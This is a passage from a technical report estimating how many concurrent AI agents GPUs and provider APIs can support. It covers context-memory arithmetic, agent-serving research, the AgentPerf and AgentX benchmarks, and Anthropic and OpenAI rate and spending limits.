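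The day's $87,072 comes to about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of prefill. One answer stream running continuously at 21 tokens per second would have produced about 75,600 tokens in an hour, which comes to four cents at that average rate. An extra stream would have cost DeepSeek less than that on a node with spare capacity. If the node's total output had stopped growing, the extra stream would have slowed each of the other 700 streams by about 0.14%, which no user would have noticed.

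## Twenty agents on one GPU: how context memory limits the count

The A100 in the worked example is fast enough to serve 156 agents, but it would run out of memory for their contexts well before reaching that number. How many agents fit depends on the model and on how long their contexts grow.

### How much memory one context takes

An attention layer divides its work among parallel units called heads, and several heads can share one set of keys and values. For every token, each layer stores one key and one value per set, or "key-value head". The total is

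context memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but divides the result among the GPUs that share a model.

Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a session with 32,768 tokens of context takes 10.7 GB.

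Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total. The weights, also at two bytes each, take up 140 GB, and the remaining 500 GB has room for 46 such sessions. A real server also needs memory for intermediate results. If a tenth of the total is set aside for them, 40 sessions fit.

| Tokens of context per agent | Memory per agent | Agents that fit in 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 372 |
| 32,768 | 10.7 GB | 46 |
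| 131,072 | 42.9 GB | 11 |

An agent's context can grow from a length near the top of this table to one near the bottom, as in the tasks Guo and colleagues describe. A server that fits 300 agents when they start can therefore run out of memory an hour later, even if nobody adds more.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a dense model slightly larger than the one in the A100 example, needs 262,144 bytes of memory per token of context. At that rate, the 26 GB left on the A100 would hold only three contexts of 32,768 tokens.

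These counts assume that the server can use nearly all of its free memory. Earlier servers often reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, sized for the longest possible output, and much of that space stayed empty. PagedAttention, which Kwon, Li and colleagues introduced with vLLM in 2023, instead assigns memory in small blocks as the text grows. Most current serving software does something similar.

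### What happened with 20 agents

*TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues, November 2026) reports what happens when agents need several times more context memory than the GPU has. The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on a single H100 NVL with 94 GB. The model needs 96 KiB of context memory per token, less than a third of what Llama-3-70B needs. With the weights loaded, about 32 GiB remained for context (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). A context of 50,000 tokens takes 4.6 GiB, so the GPU could hold about six such contexts.

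The agents' tasks came from four benchmarks covering web research, multi-step questions and work in a terminal. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded 50 tasks from each benchmark and replayed them with 12, 16 or 20 agents at a time, so that every test had the same text and tool delays. When an agent finished a task, it took the next one. Contexts could reach 100,000 tokens, although each call typically added only 1,000 to 2,500.

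When GPU memory filled up, the server could fetch contexts back from 64 GiB of ordinary memory or from solid-state drives (SSDs). With 20 agents, the contexts of all unfinished tasks came to 127 GiB, about four times the space on the GPU. The GPU executed only four to nine requests at once, however many agents were active. Some of the other agents were waiting for tools, but up to 14 were ready to continue and couldn't. On average, up to half of the active agents were waiting for the server to restore their context.

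The delays came largely from the server making space by removing the blocks that had gone unused for longest, which often belonged to an agent in the middle of a tool call. Tool calls usually lasted longer than idle blocks were kept, so the agent's context was gone by the time the tool finished. Up to 76% of requests had to wait for an SSD before producing their first token, and reading a 5 GiB context took 1 to 2.5 seconds.

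Jaiswal and colleagues' system, TripleKV, predicts when a tool will finish and starts copying the context from the SSD into ordinary memory shortly beforehand. With this change, fewer than 10% of requests waited for an SSD. The server completed up to 40% more requests per second on one benchmark, but no more than before on the terminal tasks. Throughput stayed about the same as the number of agents rose from 12 to 20, so adding the last eight mostly reduced each agent's share of the output.

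Jaiswal and colleagues also tested Continuum, which avoids the copying by keeping contexts on the GPU during tool calls. With Continuum, some agents resumed immediately while others waited a very long time. TripleKV completed up to 3.5 times as many requests per second.

### Why an operator can start more agents than can run

A waiting agent needs no space on the GPU, so an operator can start a twentieth agent even when the GPU is full. In the TripleKV experiment, 20 agents had unfinished tasks, but the GPU held at most nine requests at a time.

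It can be useful to have more agents than the GPU can execute at once, since some can use it while others wait for tools. But too many agents can reduce the total work done. Shao and colleagues replayed 4,427 model calls by coding agents on eight H20 GPUs, with no ordinary memory available for storing context. The job took 212 minutes with 16 agents working at a time and 159 minutes, a quarter less, with eight. The 16 agents kept pushing one another's contexts out of memory, so the server had to process 89.7 million tokens of input instead of 41.5 million.

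*Contexture* (Hong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory more directly by changing only the amount available for context on an H200. The server completed at most 0.59 agent sessions per minute with room for 1.5 million tokens, 0.45 with room for 1 million, and 0.35 with room for 760,000. Roughly halving the context memory therefore reduced the maximum output by about 40%.

An operator can fit more agents on the same GPUs by storing less context for each agent or by keeping some of it outside GPU memory. The published methods differ a lot in how many more agents they allow and in their drawbacks.

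### Storing shared text once

With prefix caching, the server can keep a single copy of the instructions that all agents share. Suppose the first 8,192 tokens of every 32,768-token context on the Llama server are identical. The server stores the 2.7 GB for these tokens once, each agent needs another 8.1 GB of its own, and 61 agents fit instead of 46. The output should not get worse, because the stored keys and values are the ones the model would have computed anyway.

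This kind of sharing ends at the first token that differs, but agents that work as a group can have much more text in common after that point. In some simulations of social behaviour, for example, every agent writes a message in each round and then receives everyone else's messages. Each agent's own history comes first, so the shared messages start at a different position in each context and ordinary prefix caching can't match them.

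Bian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *TokenDance*, found that the caches of eight agents in such a simulation were 91 to 97% alike. Their system stores one cache in full and only the differences for the others. Each of the others took up about 9% of its full size with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6% with a 14-billion-parameter one. They calculated that ten agents on the smaller model would need the space of 1.8 full caches.

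The number of agents rose much less than this suggests. Bian and colleagues report up to 2.7 times as many agents as vLLM with prefix caching when each round has to finish within 1.5 seconds. One of their comparisons, at a high request rate, has eight agents against two. The gain is probably limited partly because the server has to rebuild an agent's full cache in GPU memory before the agent can run. Computing time also limits how many agents can finish a round in time.

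TokenDance also reduces accuracy somewhat, because it reuses most keys and values that the model computed in a different context and recomputes only those that differ most. It wouldn't help 20 coding agents working on 20 separate projects much, since they share little beyond their instructions. The main comparisons went up to only ten agents on an A100, with small models from an older generation.

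### Dropping text that later steps have replaced

A coding agent may read a file, change it and read it again, which leaves both versions in its context. Hong and colleagues wrote rules that detect this from the tool calls alone. When the agent rereads or edits a file, the rules mark the earlier reading as a candidate for removal. They do the same with a command's earlier output when the agent runs the command again. In the team's recorded sessions, the rules marked 64% of the tokens in the final contexts.

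Removing old text from a context invalidates the cached keys and values of everything after it, so the server must process that later text again. In one test, Hong and colleagues removed 2,000 tokens from a context of 64,000, and the server had to reprocess 41,000 tokens instead of 1,500. The other agents on the GPU slowed down sharply while it did so. Contexture therefore removes text immediately only if the server has already lost the cache for what follows it. Otherwise, it waits until running requests occupy 80% of the context memory, and then removes the text only if the cached text this would invalidate is at most six times as long as the text removed.

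Hong and colleagues tested eight combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They required nine out of ten sessions to take at most ten times as long as they would on an otherwise idle server. Within this rather generous limit, Contexture completed 20 to 73% more sessions per minute than the best of several alternatives, which included leaving the context unchanged and having the model summarise it.

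These gains come from replayed sessions, in which an agent can't react to missing text. When Hong and colleagues ran one of the eight combinations with live agents, the gain was 13%, compared with 23% in the replay. This single comparison suggests that the other replay figures may also be somewhat too high.

In separate tests with live agents, accuracy with Contexture was on average 1.4 percentage points higher than with the full context, and 3.7 points lower in the worst case. A cruder method, which replaces all but the ten most recent tool outputs with placeholders, completed more sessions than Contexture in three of the eight combinations. But its accuracy fell by 9 to 28 points in those three, so many of the extra sessions probably ended in failure.

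Summaries were of limited help because many harnesses summarise a context only when it reaches a fixed length, regardless of how full the server is. In one test, the context memory stayed at least 95% full for 20 minutes while no session reached the limit of 128,000 tokens. Each summary also made the agent wait, typically for 91 seconds.

### Moving idle context off the GPU

Ordinary memory is cheaper than GPU memory, and a server usually has more of it. But moving contexts there, called offloading, only helps if they remain there until their agents resume. While one agent waits, the server may process the contexts of all the others, so Shao and colleagues estimate the space needed as the average context memory per agent multiplied by the number of agents minus one.

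For their 16 coding agents, this came to 11.4 GiB of ordinary memory per GPU. The measured times agree well with the estimate:

| Ordinary memory for context, per GPU | Time to finish the job |
|---|---|
| None | 212 minutes |
| 5 GiB | 209 minutes |
| 10 GiB | 161 minutes |
| 20 GiB | 128 minutes |
| 40 GiB | 124 minutes |

With 5 GiB, the server had to delete 79% of the stored pieces before the agent's next call, so copying them had almost no benefit. With 20 GiB, the job took 39% less time than with 5 GiB. It was also faster than with eight agents and no offloading, so the larger group was worthwhile once it had enough memory.

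On H800 GPUs, offloading made every run slower, by 8 to 87%. An H800 computes much faster than an H20, but its connection to ordinary memory is the same speed, so it can often recompute a context faster than it can fetch one. The TripleKV experiment used an H100, a close relative of the H800, but its results don't contradict this. Jaiswal and colleagues compared their system only with others that keep or offload contexts, and did not test whether discarding and recomputing them would have been faster.

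This kind of offloading lets more agents wait without losing their context, but it doesn't directly let more of them run at once, because each agent's context has to return to the GPU before the agent can run.

High-bandwidth flash, a proposed kind of storage that sits next to the GPU, could change this because it is fast enough for the model to read context from it during decoding. In *Lachesis*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a server with eight B200 GPUs and assumed 512 GiB per stack of flash, compared with 24 GiB per stack of normal GPU memory. When running groups of agents and sub-agents, the simulated server produced 7.6 to 9.2 times as many tokens per second as the best server without flash.

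Most of this gain came from the extra capacity. The paper's own method for choosing which context goes into flash raised throughput by 0% to 68%, but its main purpose is to make the flash last longer. Flash wears out as it is written to, and in the worst case it would have lasted only 2.2 years if the server filled the normal memory first. The method keeps short-lived text, such as a sub-agent's working notes, out of the flash as far as possible. In the simulations with groups of agents, this extended the flash's life beyond the five-year warranty.

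All of these figures depend on projected hardware and on users accepting slow output, since the service level allowed each decode step to take nine times as long as it would with one request per GPU.

### Models that need less memory per token

A model's designers can also make room for more agents by having attention heads share keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 64 attention heads in each layer, and each group of eight shares one set. If every head had its own, a context of 32,768 tokens would take 86 GB, and only five such contexts would fit on the eight-GPU server.

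Some current models reduce context memory further by combining ordinary attention with linear attention. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models that Hong and colleagues used, is an example. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size state however long the context becomes, so only the ordinary attention layers store keys and values for every token.

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, and the weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 27 GB at one byte per weight. The rest held 1.5 million tokens of context, so each token needed at most 76 KB. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which uses ordinary attention in every layer, needs more than three times as much memory per token.

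One drawback is that the server can resume a linear-attention layer only from points where it has saved the layer's state. This is why removing 2,000 tokens took so much computation in Hong and colleagues' test. Only about 32,000 tokens followed the cut, but the server had to go back to an earlier saved point and process 41,000.

Agents also use up much of the memory that such a model saves. In Hong and colleagues' benchmarks, the minimum length of the longest tenth of sessions ranged from 100,000 to 228,000 tokens, depending on the test. The H200 still ran out of context memory before computing power.

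### How much context live sessions hold at Microsoft

The experiments so far involved at most a few dozen agents. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, October 2026) analysed records of 121 million model calls from Microsoft's M365 office software. Deep Research, the most agent-like of the four services, searches company documents and writes reports. It made 17 million calls in 691,000 sessions over eight days in June 2026.

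Microsoft doesn't disclose its models' details, so all of Arya and colleagues' memory figures are estimates. They converted tokens to bytes using the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, which are the same as in the Llama-3-70B example. The figures would be 70% lower for a model that needs 96 KiB per token, like the one in the TripleKV experiment.

On this basis, a typical Deep Research session needed 25.7 GiB at its largest, and one in a hundred needed more than 81.6 GiB, which exceeds the memory of an 80 GB GPU. At the busiest moment, 11,358 sessions were live. Reserving enough GPU memory for each session's largest context, from its first call to its last, would have taken up to 501.8 TB, the entire memory of almost 6,300 H100s, with no room left for model weights.

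The model would have been working on these sessions for only 5.6% of the time the server held their context. The median gap between calls was about eight seconds, but some users came back hours or days later, and the longest gap was 7.9 days.

Most of this memory is therefore easy to recover. If the server discarded a session's context after an hour without a call, peak memory use would fall from 501.8 to 140.8 TB, and the share of calls that need a full recomputation would rise only from 4.07% to 4.53%. With a 15-minute limit, the peak would be 97.2 TB and the share 5.2%. Much shorter limits start to affect agents that are still working. At one minute, 14.1% of calls would need recomputation.

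When memory is much tighter, discarding idle sessions isn't enough. Arya and colleagues simulated the busiest hour with a tenth of the memory its contexts needed. When the server discarded the least recently used contexts, 63% of calls had to recompute theirs. When the server knew exactly when each session would return, 31% still had to.

Compressing contexts instead of deleting them worked better. The server stored each compressed copy at four bits per number, a quarter of the normal size, and deleted copies only when space ran out again. The share of calls that needed recomputation fell to 13.6%, or to between 15 and 19% after allowing for the extra data needed to convert the numbers back. The simulation didn't include the conversion time or measure whether the agents' answers got worse. In published tests of Llama models, the losses in quality were small, but those tests used single requests,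 and errors might matter more over a long task.

Spare memory elsewhere in the fleet is often of little use to an agent. When a session's next call went to the same deployment, the server's cache already held 89% of the context on average, compared with 29% when the call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region. To use that spare memory, an operator has to either keep sending each agent to the same deployment or move the agent's context with it.

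## How many coding agents one system can serve: the AgentPerf and AgentX benchmarks

Most tests of context memory use fairly small models on a few GPUs, and each research team sets its own limit on how slow the agents may become. Two benchmarks published in 2026 run the same recorded coding work on many server systems, using some of the largest models with public weights. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, published AA-AgentPerf in June, and SemiAnalysis published AgentX in August. Both measure how many agents a system can supply with output and how quickly, but they don't check whether the agents' code works.

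### How AgentPerf finds the largest number

AgentPerf uses recordings of agents fixing problems in public code repositories. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a session has up to 200 turns. The input to each model call ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and averages 27,000.

During a test, each simulated agent works through a recorded session one call at a time, pausing wherever the original agent ran a tool. When it finishes one session, it starts another, so it always has a session to work through.

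The test starts with a few agents and doubles the number until the system misses a target for speed or waiting time. A binary search then finds the limit. If a system passes with 64 agents and fails with 128, the next attempt uses 96, then 80 or 112 depending on the result. Measurements count only after all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds.

At launch, the benchmark had three service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters:

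| Service level | Output speed per agent | Longest wait for the first token | Time to write 150 tokens at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The last column uses 150 tokens because that is about the median output in the recordings, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-AgentPerf*. Under the targets, a quarter of the model calls may fall below the required speed, and one in 20 may exceed the waiting-time limit.

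### The launch results

*AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the results that Artificial Analysis published on 12 June. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 closely linked Nvidia GPUs. The B300 is a GPU of the same generation in an ordinary server, the MI355X is a competing chip from AMD, and the H200 is from Nvidia's previous generation.

| System | Agents per megawatt | Agents per GPU |
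|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 61,354 | 57.5 |
| B300 | 21,053 | not given |
| MI355X | 3,551 | not given |
| H200 | 2,594 | 1.4 |

Sources differ on the service level behind these figures. Vaughan assigns them to level 1, at 20 tokens per second. A technical post by NVIDIA gives the same numbers, rounded, but labels them "SLO=30" and lists the three speed targets as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second. An AI-generated summary at the top of that post puts the comparison at level 3. But another NVIDIA post for the launch cites 20 and 60 tokens per second, as Artificial Analysis does. The technical post may have used targets from an earlier draft of the benchmark.

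The figures therefore almost certainly belong to the lowest level, but its target could have been either 20 or 30 tokens per second. The difference matters little for the GB300's capacity. Both versions allow a 10-second wait, and a system that can serve 57.5 agents per GPU at 30 tokens per second each can also serve them at 20. At 20 tokens per second, 57.5 is thus either the measured result or an underestimate.

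At 57.5 agents per GPU, a full rack of 72 GPUs would serve 4,140 agents at once. With H200s, 72 GPUs would serve about 100 agents, and a typical eight-GPU server would serve about 11.

Dividing the two columns also gives the power that each GPU drew during the test, about 940 watts for the GB300 and 540 for the H200. That comes to 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 386 on the H200. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents per GPU but only 24 times as many per megawatt, because each of its GPUs uses more power.

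A single GB300 could not serve a team with 50 agents, although Vaughan concludes that the team would need either one GB300 or 36 H200s. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 800 GB, and one GB300 has less than 300 GB of memory, so the operator has to pay for several GPUs before the first agent can start. The figure of 57.5 is an average for a large, full system. A team with 50 agents would leave much of even a small deployment unused, so a fifty-first agent would cost almost nothing extra.

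The H200's result also depends heavily on the model. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, so a model with 800 GB of weights leaves little room for the agents' contexts. Raj and colleagues ran 64 to 128 coding tasks at a time on one H200, using a model small enough to fit on it.

### Tuning, power and simulated tools

NVIDIA supplied the software configurations for the GB300 and B300. Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and MI355X itself because no vendor had submitted configurations for them, and it warns that these two systems may have more room for improvement. Some of the 24-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 is probably due to the GB300's extra tuning.

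Comparing the GB300 with the B300 avoids most of this problem, because the chips are of the same generation and NVIDIA tuned both. The GB300 rack still served 2.9 times as many agents per megawatt, because with 72 linked GPUs an operator can spread the model's experts more widely and assign separate GPUs to prefill and decode.

The power figures cover the GPUs and their memory but not CPUs, networking or cooling, so a data centre with one megawatt in total would serve fewer than 61,354 agents. If half of that power reached the GPUs, for example, it would serve about 31,000.

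The benchmark also replaces each tool call with a pause instead of running the tool. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the pauses are drawn from the durations of real calls, with a median of about one second and a maximum of five. Production records cited by Guo and colleagues show that real agents sometimes wait much longer. Longer pauses leave more GPU time for other agents but also keep idle contexts in memory, so the benchmark's short pauses could make its count of agents too low or too high.

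The agents' tools also need machines to run on. At the 185 MB that Zheng and colleagues measured for an idle coding agent, 4,140 agents need 766 GB of main memory. Reserving 2 to 4 GB per agent for peak use would take 8 to 17 TB. A rack that can serve 4,140 agents therefore needs quite a few ordinary servers alongside it.

### Fewer agents at higher speeds

Artificial Analysis has since changed the benchmark, so newer results don't include a figure directly comparable to the earlier 57.5 agents per GPU. The current version tests each system at a fixed set of agent counts instead of searching for the largest number that passes. It plots total throughput against the speed of individual calls and keeps only the configurations that no other configuration on the same system beats on both measures. The main result is now throughput per megawatt, and that throughput includes cached input tokens.

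The new format shows more clearly that no machine has a single capacity. SemiAnalysis presents its AgentX results in the same way. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison*, a GB200 rack, the predecessor of the GB300, runs a model with 744 billion parameters at three speeds:

| Output speed per user | Total throughput per GPU | Approximate number of agents, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
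| 145 tokens per second | 17,241 tokens per second | 100% |
| 198 tokens per second | 13,699 tokens per second | 58% |
| 252 tokens per second | 9,830 tokens per second | 33% |

The last column is total throughput divided by speed. It is only a rough guide because the calculation treats the mix of input and output as constant. When each agent has to run 74% faster, the rack loses 43% of its total throughput and can serve only about a third as many agents.

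Operators' settings can differ even more. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* listed 147 AgentPerf configurations by November 2026. NVIDIA submitted several for Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, running a smaller DeepSeek model called V4.1 Flash. One uses eight GPUs to process a single request at a time, as fast as possible. Another uses eight GPUs but allows up to 1,023 requests on each of the four that do the decoding, or about 4,100 in all. These are software limits, and the number of requests the system can handle at a given service level may be much lower.

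NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on AgentX, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The ratio probably depends as much on how few agents the GB300 can serve at that speed as on how many Vera Rubin can. The gap could be much smaller at 20 tokens per second, where the GB300 does well.

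### AgentX and its recorded sessions

AgentX uses 393 Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded from its own staff. Building the dataset cost more than $3 million, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The recordings preserve the length and timing of each call and which parts of its input repeat earlier text, but not the prompts or code. The benchmark fills in artificial text with the same pattern.

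The sessions are long and heavy on input. The median call has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Sub-agents are used in 44% of the sessions. The vLLM team, which used the benchmark to improve its software, counted a median of 43 turns per session and a median of four sub-agents in the sessions that had any. SemiAnalysis selected only sessions with at least 20 calls, so short tasks are missing. The staff of one research firm also may not be typical users.

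More than 96% of the input repeats text that the server has already processed. If the server still has all of that text in its cache, it needs to prefill less than 4% of the input. This is a large part of why one GPU can serve many agents with such long contexts.

A server reaches the full 96% only if it has enough memory for every session. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s with 384 sessions and on eight B200s with 196. About 92 or 93% of the input came from cache on both servers, but the B200s fetched almost 20% from slower main memory, compared with 1.4% for the B300s. A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, yet the eight B300s had room for 43 million tokens of context and the B200s for 22 million. The weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory is available for the agents' context.

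AgentX makes serving harder in one respect than it might be in practice. Each repeated session starts with a unique marker, so it can't reuse another session's cache, even for instructions they share.

### The count for three models on AgentX

For each of three models, the vLLM team selected the highest-throughput configuration that kept output above 50 tokens per second. The speed is based on the 90th-percentile gap between tokens, so most output arrives faster than the table shows. The last two columns divide the team's figures by the number of GPUs or sessions.

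| Model | GPUs | Sessions at once | Output speed | Sessions per GPU | Hardware cost per session-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 12 GB300s | 256 | 58.3 tokens per second | 21 | $0.11 |
| MiniMax M3, 428 billion | 2 B300s | 24 | 74.2 tokens per second | 12 | $0.19 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 16 GB300s | 48 | 62.7 tokens per second | 3 | $0.77 |

The cost per session is based on the estimated total cost of owning the GPUs, which is lower than the rent a customer would pay. It is also an average over a full system, so if the DeepSeek deployment had only one session, that session would cost the whole $27.72 an hour.

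DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost four times as many parameters as MiniMax M3, but its deployment serves more sessions per GPU. The hardware and speeds differ somewhat, so the comparison isn't exact, but parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how many agents a GPU can serve. The design of the model's attention layers and the number of GPUs working together also matter a lot.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, the AgentX result is 21 sessions per GPU and the AgentPerf result is 57.5 agents per GPU. The two are compatible because the tests differ. AgentX has much longer contexts, and vLLM's configuration delivers two to three times the speed of AgentPerf's lowest level. AgentX results also count sessions, so a session with four sub-agents running counts once even though it contains five agent instances. Operators should check which benchmark is closer to their planned work before using either figure.

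### More output from the same GPUs

The vLLM team nearly doubled the throughput of one setup by changing a scheduling rule. The server can process only a limited number of input tokens in each pass. By default, vLLM handles requests in order of arrival, so a new sub-agent with tens of thousands of unprocessed tokens can use up the whole limit for many passes in a row. Agents returning a short tool result have to wait behind it, although their requests need very little computation.

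The team limited each request to 512 input tokens per pass, which left room for the short requests. On B300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the servers processed up to 93% more tokens per second, and each agent received its output about 2.3 times as fast. The team didn't measure how many more agents the servers could handle, but since both total throughput and speed per agent rose, the same GPUs could presumably serve more agents before missing a speed target.

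In exchange, the new sub-agent waits longer for its first token. An operator with a strict limit on that wait would have to choose a higher cap and accept a smaller gain.

A change to SGLang, another serving program, shows how much such a limit can matter. When several GPUs shared a model, prefill on one held up decoding on the others, so SGLang's developers added an option that forces some decoding between prefills. Quilici and colleagues report that this raised output throughput by 141% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost eliminated the longest gaps between tokens, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. AgentPerf's most lenient service level allowed only 10 seconds, so its original search would have rejected both versions at this load, and the extra output would not have increased the agent count.

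Some improvements have no such drawback. SGLang had been compiling new GPU code for nearly every context length, and context lengths change constantly in agent sessions. After the developers made one compiled version work for all lengths, output throughput with 384 sessions rose by 26.75% and the average wait for the first token fell by 36.25%.

The vLLM team found that keeping each agent's session on the same GPU worked better than any rule it tried for spreading the load by sending the agent's next call to the least busy GPU. Moving a session meant copying its context to the new GPU, where the copy took up memory that other agents could have used. Spreading the load more evenly could therefore reduce the number of requests the system processed at once.

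Comparisons between chips can go out of date within days for the same reason. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, AMD's MI355X matched the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B200 running vLLM until 21 August 2026, when updates to vLLM put the B200 ahead.

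## Running agents through a provider's API: how rate limits set the count

Many people who run agents don't host the model themselves. Their harness sends each request to the API (application programming interface) of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, with a secret key that identifies their account. An agent that holds such a key can start another instance by launching one more harness process with its own prompt.

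The scarce resource is the model's output, which the provider sells by the token and rations by account. The processes that run the agents are rarely scarce. Cloudflare, which hosts programs for other companies, says one account can run "tens of millions+" of agents at the same time.

When a provider bills by the token, the customer doesn't get the saving that comes from sharing a server. The sixteenth agent costs as much as the first for the same work, even if the provider's GPUs are half idle, whereas on the rented A100 it added almost nothing to the bill.

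### What providers limit

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three per-minute limits for each model, on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and an account has to stay within all of them. In December 2026, the lowest of the three standard sets of limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allowed 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the account's tier. New accounts may start below the standard limits until they have a history of use, which Anthropic describes as a protection against fraud and abuse.

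OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with limits on requests and tokens per minute and sometimes per day. The monthly usage limit rises from $100 for a new customer to $200,000 for one who has paid at least $1,000. Customers can look up their token limits for each model in their account settings.

Both companies apply these limits to the whole organisation, so creating more API keys does not raise them. Using more than one model can increase the total allowance. Anthropic sets separate limits for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so an operator who divides agents between the two can use both. At OpenAI, however, some related models share one limit.

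Neither company lists a general cap on simultaneous calls, but a limit on requests per minute implies one. The number of calls in progress equals the calls started per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If each call takes 15 seconds, a limit of 4,000 requests per minute allows 1,000 calls in progress at any moment.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its limits with a method called a token bucket. The account has a store of allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request draws on the store, and if there isn't enough left, the server refuses the request. After a pause of some length,

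allowance = the smaller of the maximum and (what was left + refill rate × length of the pause)

A limit of 2 million input tokens per minute refills continuously at about 33,300 tokens per second, so a request with 142,000 new tokens uses 4.3 seconds of refill. If the provider instead reset a counter every 60 seconds, an account that had used up its limit would have to wait for the next minute to begin.

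The maximum determines how large a burst can be. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. Ten agents that start in the same second could then have requests refused, even though together they would have used only a sixth of the minute's allowance.

### Eighty-eight agents or three

How many agents these limits allow depends largely on whether the provider counts cached input. Suppose agents like those in the AgentX recordings each make four requests per minute, with all repeated text in the cache. Their typical request has 142,000 input tokens, 96% of them repeated from earlier requests.

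Each request then has 5,680 new tokens, and each agent sends 22,720 per minute. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards the input limit on its current models, so an allowance of 2 million input tokens per minute is enough for 88 agents. They would make 352 requests per minute, far below the limit of 4,000. They would also use less than half of the output allowance if each request produced 444 tokens, the median in the recordings.

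At OpenAI, cached tokens do count towards the limit on tokens per minute. Each agent then uses 568,000 tokens of the allowance per minute, so the same 2 million covers only 3.5 agents. Running 88 agents would require a limit of about 50 million. The same listed limit can therefore allow very different numbers of agents at the two companies, although OpenAI's customers may have higher limits that make up the difference.

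The exemption for cached tokens is fairly recent. Anthropic announced it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* still listed several older models for which cached tokens counted toward the limit. The highest input limit on those models was 400,000 tokens per minute, too low for even one agent of this kind running at full pace.

With the exemption, a small change in the cached share of input greatly changes how many agents can run. If 90% of the input is cached, only 35 can run. If 99% is cached, the input limit would allow 352, but the output limit caps the number at 225.

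### The spending cap comes sooner

Cached tokens may not count toward the rate limit, but they still cost money. An example in OpenAI's documentation prices input tokens at $1 per million, tokens read from the cache at $0.10 and tokens written to it at $1.25. At these prices, not counting output, one request from the example costs about 2.1 cents, two thirds of it for cached text, and an agent that makes four requests per minute costs about $5 an hour.

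The table is based on this illustrative price for Opus 5.5 and on the assumption that Anthropic's three sets of per-minute limits belong to its three tiers in ascending order.

| | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per minute | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Agents at once | 88 | 220 | 440 |
| Monthly spending cap | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Time until these agents reach the cap | 69 minutes | 55 minutes | 91 hours |
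| Agents the cap would pay for all month | 0.1 | 0.3 | 55 |

An account on the lowest tier could therefore run 88 agents for a little over an hour, but it couldn't keep even one running all month. A higher price per token would shorten these times in proportion. OpenAI charges half the example's rate for cached reads on its newest models, which would cut the input bill by about a third.

The spending cap usually determines how many long-running agents an operator can run. The per-minute limits matter more to an operator who wants many agents for a short time or who has negotiated a higher cap.

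### Limits on sudden growth

Both providers also restrict how fast an account's usage can rise, whatever its per-minute limits. Anthropic lets an account exceed its recent peak usage of a model by a fixed amount, which varies between models, and refuses traffic above that level until usage has climbed gradually. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

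At that pace, going from 1 million tokens to the 50 million that 88 agents need takes about two and a half hours. The harness processes could all start within a minute or two, but most would have to wait to send requests.

Anthropic limits Claude Managed Agents more directly. In this service, it runs both the harness and the model, and an organisation can make at most 300 requests per minute to create new agents, sessions or working environments.

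Starting agents simultaneously can also use more input allowance, because text that isn't in the cache yet counts in full. If 16 agents each send the same 32,000 tokens of instructions before any of them are cached, they use 512,000 tokens of allowance, compared with 32,000 if the first agent's request caches the instructions and the other 15 read them from there. To make use of the cache, when a scripted job, or "dynamic workflow", starts several matching agents, Anthropic's Claude Code holds back all but the first until the model begins to answer it, for up to five seconds by default.

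The same problem can return after a pause. The cache for these workflow agents lasts five minutes by default. If all 88 agents in the example stopped for longer than that and then resumed, they would have to send 12.5 million uncached tokens in total, which is more than six minutes' worth of the allowance. No agent could work at its normal pace during that time.

### What happens to an agent at the limit

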